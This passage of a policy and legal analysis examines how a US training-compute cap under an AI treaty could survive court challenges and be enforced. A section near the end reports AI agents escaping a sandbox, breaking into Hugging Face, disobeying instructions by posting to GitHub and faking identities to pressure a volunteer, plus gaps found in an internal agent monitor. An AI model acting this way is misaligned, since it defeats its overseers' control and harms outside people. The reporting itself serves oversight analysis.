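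The refusal is mildly encouraging for a treaty's reporting duties, but it was an early ruling and concerned summaries of data, not limits on training. The wording of a reporting duty would also matter. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. A law implementing a treaty would therefore be safer if it required developers to report the size and date of each training run than if it made them publish their views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

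A release licence is riskier because it stops a developer from publishing until an official agrees. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such licences if the procedure protects applicants. In a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland, the Supreme Court required the censors to decide quickly and the courts to review their decisions promptly. The auditing network that Scholefield and colleagues propose could pause development for as long as it judged the risk unacceptable, so American law might have to add a deadline and a right to go to court.

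Developers could also argue that a test for dangerous abilities is a test of content, because officials who block a model for explaining how to make a pathogen are objecting to what it tells people. The government would call the model a tool that helps someone commit a crime. Courts have not settled which description is right.

### Property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A developer might argue that a cap took part of its data centre's value, but courts rarely treat lost profit alone as a taking. They consider the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of rule that caused the loss.

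Andrus v. Allard (1979) is a useful precedent for a release licence. Two laws protecting birds, one of which carries out the treaty with Britain and later treaties, prohibited traders from selling artefacts containing feathers from eagles and other protected birds, even artefacts obtained before the laws applied. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, since the traders could still keep the artefacts or charge people to see them. A developer that could use a model internally but not sell it would be in a similar position.

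Reporting duties raise a harder problem, because the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the result depended on what a pesticide maker could expect when it gave data to the government. The company had no claim over data submitted when the law openly allowed disclosure, but might have one over data submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality. This reasoning helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, before California passed the law. But Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would have to explain why compliance would expose its secrets but not theirs.

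SB 53 reduces the risk by letting developers remove trade secrets from their public reports. A treaty might need more protection, since foreign inspectors would see some of the information. Congress could tell developers exactly what inspectors will see before they train a model, and require the inspectors to keep it confidential.

A developer that won a takings case would usually receive money. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that courts generally need not block a rule when the owner can claim compensation afterwards. Takings claims could therefore make a treaty expensive without stopping the United States from complying with it.

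### Fair notice and good reasons

The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the law protects. Congress doesn't have to hear each affected company when it passes a general rule, so a clearly worded numerical cap or standard reporting form would raise few problems. Refusing a licence to one named developer is an individual decision, so it could require notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher think the risk is small, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

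The government must often share some of its evidence too. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases about federal agencies, ruled on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". It held that officials must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply, unless they can show a particular need for urgency. Suppose B's spies told Washington about a run above the cap, and officials wanted to stop it at once. They would have a good case for urgency if the run was due to finish in two weeks, but a weaker one if the developer had only ordered the chips.

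Agencies must also give good reasons for their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. The act does not apply to Congress, so if Congress writes 10²⁷ FLOP into a statute, a developer cannot have it set aside by arguing that 10²⁸ would have been more sensible. But an agency that chooses the number, or decides how developers must count computing spread over several data centres, has to defend its reasoning. Reporting forms carry the same risk on a smaller scale. A licensing agency is the most exposed, because each refusal is a new decision that a developer can challenge.

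The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a draft rule and consider comments before adopting it. Mark and Scher fear this process may be too slow for AI. The act exempts rules that involve foreign affairs, and a rule carrying out a treaty might qualify. But courts read the exemption narrowly, and the agency would still need to explain the final rule.

### Clear authority from Congress

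The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress, makes it harder for a president to impose a cap under an old statute. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court applied the doctrine and found that a little-used section of a 1970 law was too weak a basis for the Environmental Protection Agency to move the country's electricity production away from coal.

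In February 2026 the Court ruled on a measure closer to foreign policy, Trump's tariffs on most of the world. He had imposed them under an emergency law that allows presidents to "regulate" imports. In Learning Resources v. Trump, six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Three of them, including Chief Justice John Roberts, relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A president who imposed a training cap without new legislation could cite the dissent, but would still need an existing statute that covered training.

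A release licence based on export law, like the controls of June 2026, would face much the same objection as such a cap. A duty to report large runs has a better chance of surviving a challenge, because it costs developers far less. An act of Congress that expressly imposed any of these rules would remove the objection, because the doctrine governs only how courts read unclear laws.

Even a clear act may not cover later changes to the treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol meet regularly to adjust its limits on chemicals. An environmental group claimed that an American rule on the pesticide methyl bromide allowed more than the members had agreed at these meetings. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim, holding that the members' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If the members of an AI treaty tightened the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, American developers could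 therefore keep to the old cap until Congress, or an agency that Congress had authorised, adopted the new one.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

The most important lawsuits so far between a frontier developer and the US government grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Challenges to a designation under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two cases.

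| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim relief | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Notice | Officials should have given it first | Later notice was enough |

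Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the first result in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found the government's fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it that they were "very close". The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three disputed measures. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

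Both courts had to decide what control Anthropic keeps over a model the Pentagon is using. Lin found that the company cannot alter or switch off such a model, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not rely on old ones forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, reading the statute as a protection against deliberate and deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic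 in court, warns that the majority's reading could make an open disagreement over contract terms count as a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

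Lin's ruling gives a treaty partner no reason to expect American courts to strike down a training cap. She ruled against retaliation and the lack of proper process, but accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. A cap that applied to every developer would give none of them much basis for claiming retaliation. A company that had criticised the president could still have such a claim if officials enforced the cap only against it, especially if they publicised this online.

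A cap could still be struck down despite the government's win in Washington. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon extra deference on national security, which would help the government defend a treaty, but the judges were considering the military's own computer systems. When they refused interim relief in April, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during "an active military conflict" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). They might defer less to a limit on commercial research in peacetime.

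### How Congress could protect a cap

Supporters of a treaty can reply that many of these challenges would fail against a clear and neutral statute with a national security purpose. The TikTok law is good evidence for this. In April 2024 Congress ordered the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. It gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to hear challenges and delayed the ban for 270 days. That court upheld the law in December, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban was due to start.

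When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok, it applied intermediate review because Congress aimed to stop a foreign adversary from collecting Americans' data, which was unrelated to what people posted. It also gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about national security. That law affected speech far more obviously than a training cap would, since TikTok had about 170 million American users. Congress could likewise write a training cap into a statute, apply it to every developer and send all challenges to one court. Developers would then have little basis for arguing that an agency reasoned badly or lacked clear authority, and their free speech claim would probably fail.

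But the Supreme Court stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow, and the case concerned a company under the control of a foreign adversary. Courts might be more receptive to challenges from American developers. The same protections also have drawbacks. Congress would have to pass a new law whenever a number in the statute became outdated. A 270-day delay would let courts finish their work before the cap took effect, but a developer that tripled the size of its training runs every year could train a model about 2.3 times as large by the end of the delay.

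### Antitrust claims and foreign investors

Other kinds of lawsuit could make companies or governments more cautious without overturning the cap. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

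The subscribers will have to show a real agreement, not just similar statements by several executives. Companies are also allowed to jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Once Congress had imposed a cap, a developer that kept to it would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. The legal risk is greater before Congress acts. If a president signed a treaty and asked developers to hold back while Congress debated it, developers that agreed with each other to do so could be risking large damages.

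An American consumer group sued over the Nixon administration's arrangement with Japanese steelmakers, and in 1973 a federal judge declared that the president could not exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court set aside that part of the ruling because the group had dropped its antitrust claims. Congress soon gave the steelmakers immunity by statute, and it could do the same for AI developers. The Defense Production Act also offers an antitrust defence to companies that join certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government, though officials would have to show that a slowdown in AI development served national defence.

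Foreign shareholders may have another route through investment treaties, many of which let investors from one country bring a claim against another country's government before an international tribunal. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States allows such claims. Japan's SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, has no comparable treaty to use.

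Tribunals have often accepted neutral rules that protect the public. In 2005 one rejected a claim of nearly $1 billion by the Canadian company Methanex over California's ban on a petrol additive that had polluted drinking water. In 2016 another rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packets, giving weight to the international tobacco treaty that supported them. An AI treaty could similarly help a government defend its rules on AI.

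A state that closes an existing business may have to pay its investors large sums. After Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations in 2011, the Swedish company Vattenfall brought an investment claim. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall and three other companies about €2.4 billion to settle that claim and related cases in German courts. A cap on training runs set above today's largest would give investors little to claim for, but a cap that left finished data centres idle would be more like the German case. Tribunals normally award money and leave the law in force. The members of an AI treaty could agree that it overrides their investment treaties with one another, but investors from countries outside the treaty would keep their claims.

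## Whether the state can detect and stop a company's breach

Even if the courts upheld a cap on training runs, each developer would have to decide whether to obey it. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than its gain from breaking the cap.

Suppose a run above the cap would earn a developer an extra $2 billion, and officials had a 25 per cent chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Few laws allow fines that large. The EU's AI Act limits them to 3 per cent of turnover for most providers of general-purpose models, which comes to $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. With a 25 per cent chance of being caught, that developer's expected fine would be only $375 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still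 gain $500 million.

Wrongly punishing companies that comply weakens the threat further. If officials punish 5 per cent of them, breaking the rule raises a company's risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter a breach.

### Penalties other than fines

Closing a company costs its owners all its future profits. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and the government closes only one in ten of the violators it catches. The owners would expect to lose $12.5 billion by breaking the cap, about six times their gain. But the threat would not deter developers who thought the government would never carry it out. The Pentagon's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude suggests that a government may need a company's models too badly to close it.

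A threat to cut off a developer's supply of new chips is easier to believe than a threat to close the company, because it is milder. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. A developer that lost this access could keep selling its existing models, so its customers, including the armed forces, would suffer less than if it closed. But it would struggle to train its next model while its rivals continued training theirs.

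Shareholders pay a company's fines, but personal criminal liability punishes the executives who decide to break the rules. American export law already allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An executive offered a $20 million bonus for a forbidden training run might well refuse if it carried a 25 per cent chance of prison, even if the run made financial sense for the company.

All these threats can deter a company only if its gain from a breach is limited. A developer that expected a larger model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might value the run at far more than $2 billion. The state would then do better to stop the run, or seize the model before the company could use it, than to rely on punishment afterwards.

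### What American officials can see

To stop a training run, officials have to know where large numbers of chips are, find out what the chips are doing, understand the results and act in time. If they had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, they would succeed at all four only 24 per cent of the time.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, knows the most about where chips go. Congress gave it $235 million for 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, put its enforcement arm at 299 positions and $122 million in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*. It had 25 officials stationed abroad, up from the 12 export control officers that Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a year earlier. These officials look for chips that leave the country or change hands overseas.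 They have no general duty to track chips in American data centres. A treaty law could give them one, and the largest sites are hard to hide.

Officials know less about what the chips are doing. Since Biden's reporting rule ended, no federal rule has required developers to disclose large training runs. BIS can demand records when it suspects an export violation, but an ordinary domestic training run isn't one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which suppliers check and record who their customers are. A similar scheme at home could help officials find a developer that rented chips from several cloud companies to keep each order small, but it would not cover a developer that owned its data centre.

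Understanding the results requires people who can evaluate advanced models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, has that expertise, but it works through voluntary agreements and cannot order a company to hand over a model or open its records. Its staff numbers and budget are hard to find in public documents, so a treaty partner would have trouble judging how much testing it could do. BIS wants more technical staff too. Its 2027 budget request includes 38 engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal cases, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

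The government can act quickly once it decides to. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a government letter. Building a case takes much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. An agent who divided a working year equally among them would have about five days for each.

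The same 2027 request would add 290 agents and raise the bureau's budget to $450 million. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the agents would pay for themselves through fines. That argument suits a treaty regulator poorly, because a regulator that deterred every breach would collect no fines.

A treaty partner would also want to know whether BIS's funding will last. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. But GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce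 plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

### How many chips smugglers got past the controls

American controls on chip sales to China are the best evidence of how well BIS can enforce a rule about computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

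Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold, and got about 700,000. It combined the two by running many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers.

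Two other groups had already made estimates. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate partly on 132 online listings for controlled chips in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives all the estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
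| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

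The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials detect between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. So the 25 per cent chance of detection in the developer's calculation is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

At that rate, fines alone would barely deter a smuggler. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler who bought $1 million of chips could gain $500,000 to $1 million. The maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the transaction, or $2 million here. That fine would deter smuggling only if officials punished more than 25 to 50 per cent of sales. Penalties are rising, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), but many smugglers live where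 American officials cannot collect fines.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the diverted chips that Epoch AI counted. In one, federal prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

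Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the case. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which relies mostly on press reports citing unnamed officials. The Commerce Department maintains that it acted "strictly by the book". Lawmakers and state officials are asking whether Nvidia itself skirted the rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). Prosecutors have finished some smaller cases, including one that ended in a plea deal over nearly 1,800 H100s sold through the company Hao Global.

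A two-year investigation can still lead to a smuggler's punishment and reveal earlier shipments, but it would be far too slow to stop a 100-day training run.

### Why a developer is easier to police than a smuggler

In some respects, a frontier developer is easier to catch than a chip smuggler. A smuggler can split a shipment among shell companies in several countries, and selling the chips inside China is legal. A developer training a very large model has to gather its chips at one site, or connect a few large sites, and power them for months.

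In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s. That is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in two years. They would draw roughly 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized gas power station. Newer chips would need less power, but the site would still be large enough for a utility company and a local planning office to notice, and it would probably be visible in satellite images.

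Belfield makes the fullest case that frontier AI is unusually easy to regulate. Governments would need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each of which trains a frontier model once or twice a year. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A regulator could therefore learn from a handful of suppliers where most new chips go, and ask them to stop selling to a company that broke the rules. He thinks the paperwork would be affordable for any company that can fund such training runs.

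This argument is strong for chips and buildings but weaker for how they are used. A data centre that trains a model looks much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. A developer could describe part of a training run as customer service, or count the work at two sites as two separate runs. It could also exceed the cap by 10 per cent, which would hardly change its electricity bill. To catch these breaches, officials would need the company's internal records and staff who could interpret them.

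The Supermicro case is also a reason not to rely on a company's size and visibility to prevent a breach. Supermicro was a large, well-known American business, and its employees still allegedly moved billions of dollars of servers. But a training run needs the cooperation of many more people than a false shipping document does, and any of them could report a breach.

Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume AI progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power. The proposals would be much less useful if developers learned to train strong models with far less of it.

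### What outsiders learned inside Anthropic

An assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 suggests that counting chips may already miss much of what matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

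METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator that watched only the size of training runs would therefore have missed this acceleration.

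The public cannot check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, and it would be stronger if the reader were a rival state. But with such redactions, a treaty partner would have to trust the judgement of METR or A's regulator without seeing the reasons for it.

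Anthropic also controlled what the evaluators could examine. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the company's August risk report, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it did not redact anything. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

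Even so, access to private documents made a difference. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither version of the report was false, but a regulator with only the public one would have been more confident than the company that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

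A regulator could staff this kind of work. Keeping a team as large as METR's at each of ten developers all year would take about 25 people, less than a tenth of BIS's enforcement positions. Hiring people with the right skills and giving them a legal right to see what they asked for would be harder. Even if this kept A's government well informed, B would still know only what A chose to pass on.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

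The calculation about fines assumes that someone at the company decides to break the rule, but in 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their developers had not intended. In the best-known case, which METR later investigated, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed in July that a model had spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The model then disobeyed its instructions by posting a request to change code on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and began monitoring its whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone.

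During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real GitHub volunteer into approving malicious code, Bot Mutiny reported. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

An AI agent is unlikely to exceed a training cap by accident, because the run would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months and somebody would notice. It could much more easily break other rules a treaty might contain, such as a duty to keep untested models off the internet or to protect model weights from theft. The developer might not know about such a breach. METR and the research group Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

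A larger fine may lead a company to spend more on containment, but it won't prevent an accidental breach and may lead the company to hide one. Suppose the penalty for a hidden breach is $8 billion and officials have a 25 per cent chance of discovering it. The company expects to lose $2 billion by staying silent, so it will report the accident only if the penalty for a reported breach is lower than that.

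Leniency of this kind would let a company break the rule on purpose, take its $2 billion gain and then report an accident. Officials could remove the incentive by making the company give up whatever it gained, for example by deleting a model it had trained in breach of the rules. A company that really had broken the rule by accident would lose little from this, because it never planned to have the model.

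### Moving the work abroad

A developer that could not safely exceed the cap at home might train its model in C, a state outside the treaty, in its own data centre or through a subsidiary. Export controls show how much depends on how a law treats subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced American chips wherever they are based. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let some subsidiaries buy chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. Neither account would reassure a treaty partner much, because the officials who had to enforce the rule could not agree on what it had covered.

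A company that rents chips abroad does not need to import them. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April, Chinese companies could generally use American chips in foreign data centres legally. On 16 November BIS issued a rule that covers some of this remote use, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also limits chip sales to independent data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

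The United States could apply its training cap to American companies' operations abroad. Its sanctions on Iran and Cuba already cover foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. But it would be hard to find out what a subsidiary was doing, because American inspectors could not enter a data centre in C without C's permission. Washington could make future chip sales to C depend on that permission, which is similar to Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries with approved regulation.

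For now, few places could host a training run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, with less than a fifth going elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An American developer looking for that many chips abroad would therefore often have to rent them from another American company, which the US government could order to refuse.

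That advantage could shrink as other countries build more data centres. A developer's researchers could also leave for an independent company in C and take their knowledge of training methods with them. A cap on American companies would not cover that company, and if A had promised only that no large run would take place on its territory, a large run in C would not breach the treaty.

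## What happens to the promise when the government changes

A regulator that can find and stop a forbidden training run protects a treaty partner only while the government wants it to. The US presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each new president reversed some of his predecessor's decisions about international agreements. A later president who opposed a training cap could withdraw from the treaty, persuade Congress to repeal the domestic law, or leave both in place and stop enforcing them.

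| Method | Who decides in the United States | What B would see |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing from the treaty | In practice the president, though the law is unsettled | A formal notice, usually months in advance |
| Repealing the domestic law | Both houses of Congress and the president | Public votes |
| Not enforcing the law | The president and the officials who answer to the president | Possibly nothing |

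### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution sets out how to make treaties but has no rule on leaving them. In the 19th century, presidents usually withdrew from treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899, William McKinley ended parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland without it, and over the next hundred years acting alone became normal practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

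The leading case began when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Carter. The Congressional Research Service explains that the ruling was narrow and depended on facts such as the treaty's exit clause and Carter's decision to stop recognising Taiwan's government. In Goldwater v. Carter, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and ended the case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the dispute was for politicians to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was premature, because Congress as a whole had not opposed Carter.

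Most scholars now accept that a president may withdraw alone if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that this view rests on little more than the practice that followed Goldwater. He would require roughly the same approval for leaving an agreement as for joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that no court has adopted that rule.

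It is less clear whether Congress can forbid a withdrawal. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that the decision is the president's alone. Trump then left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. Congress responded in 2023 with a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first law of its kind.

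Powell's objection would not apply to a case under the NATO law, because Congress has now taken a position. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a statute interferes with the president's constitutional powers. But someone would need standing to sue, and members of Congress have usually failed to show it. Even if Congress added a similar clause to an AI treaty's implementing act, B could not be confident that a court would enforce it.

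If Congress had written the cap into a statute, the statute would still bind American developers after the United States withdrew from the treaty, unless Congress repealed it or had written it to apply only while the United States was a party.

### Repealing the law

Repealing a law normally requires the same votes as passing one, including 60 senators to end debate. Neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010, so a statutory cap would usually last until some members of both parties wanted to end it.

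A simple majority can sometimes weaken a law that it cannot repeal. In 2017 Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress but failed to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law. They then cut the tax penalty for going without insurance to zero, using a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The duty to have insurance stayed in the statute, but with no penalty for ignoring it. If Congress enforced a training cap through a tax on excess computing, a later majority might remove the tax in the same way.

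Agency rules are easier to undo. A new administration can replace them after a period of public comment, and Congress can cancel recent ones by simple majorities if the president agrees. In September 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report large training runs regularly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

Congress can also change the law while the United States remains in the treaty. When a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. A later statute could therefore free developers to exceed the cap, but the United States would still owe B the restraint it had promised.

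### Leaving the law unenforced

A president can stop enforcing a law without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that courts should normally not review an agency's decision to leave a violation unpunished, and the rules on standing make such decisions even harder to challenge.

One official's decision was enough to suspend the TikTok law, which was very strong by the standards of the earlier sections. It had passed with large majorities from both parties, and the Supreme Court had upheld it. On 20 January 2025, the day after the ban began, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the delay several times, until a group of mostly American investors took over the app's US business a year later.

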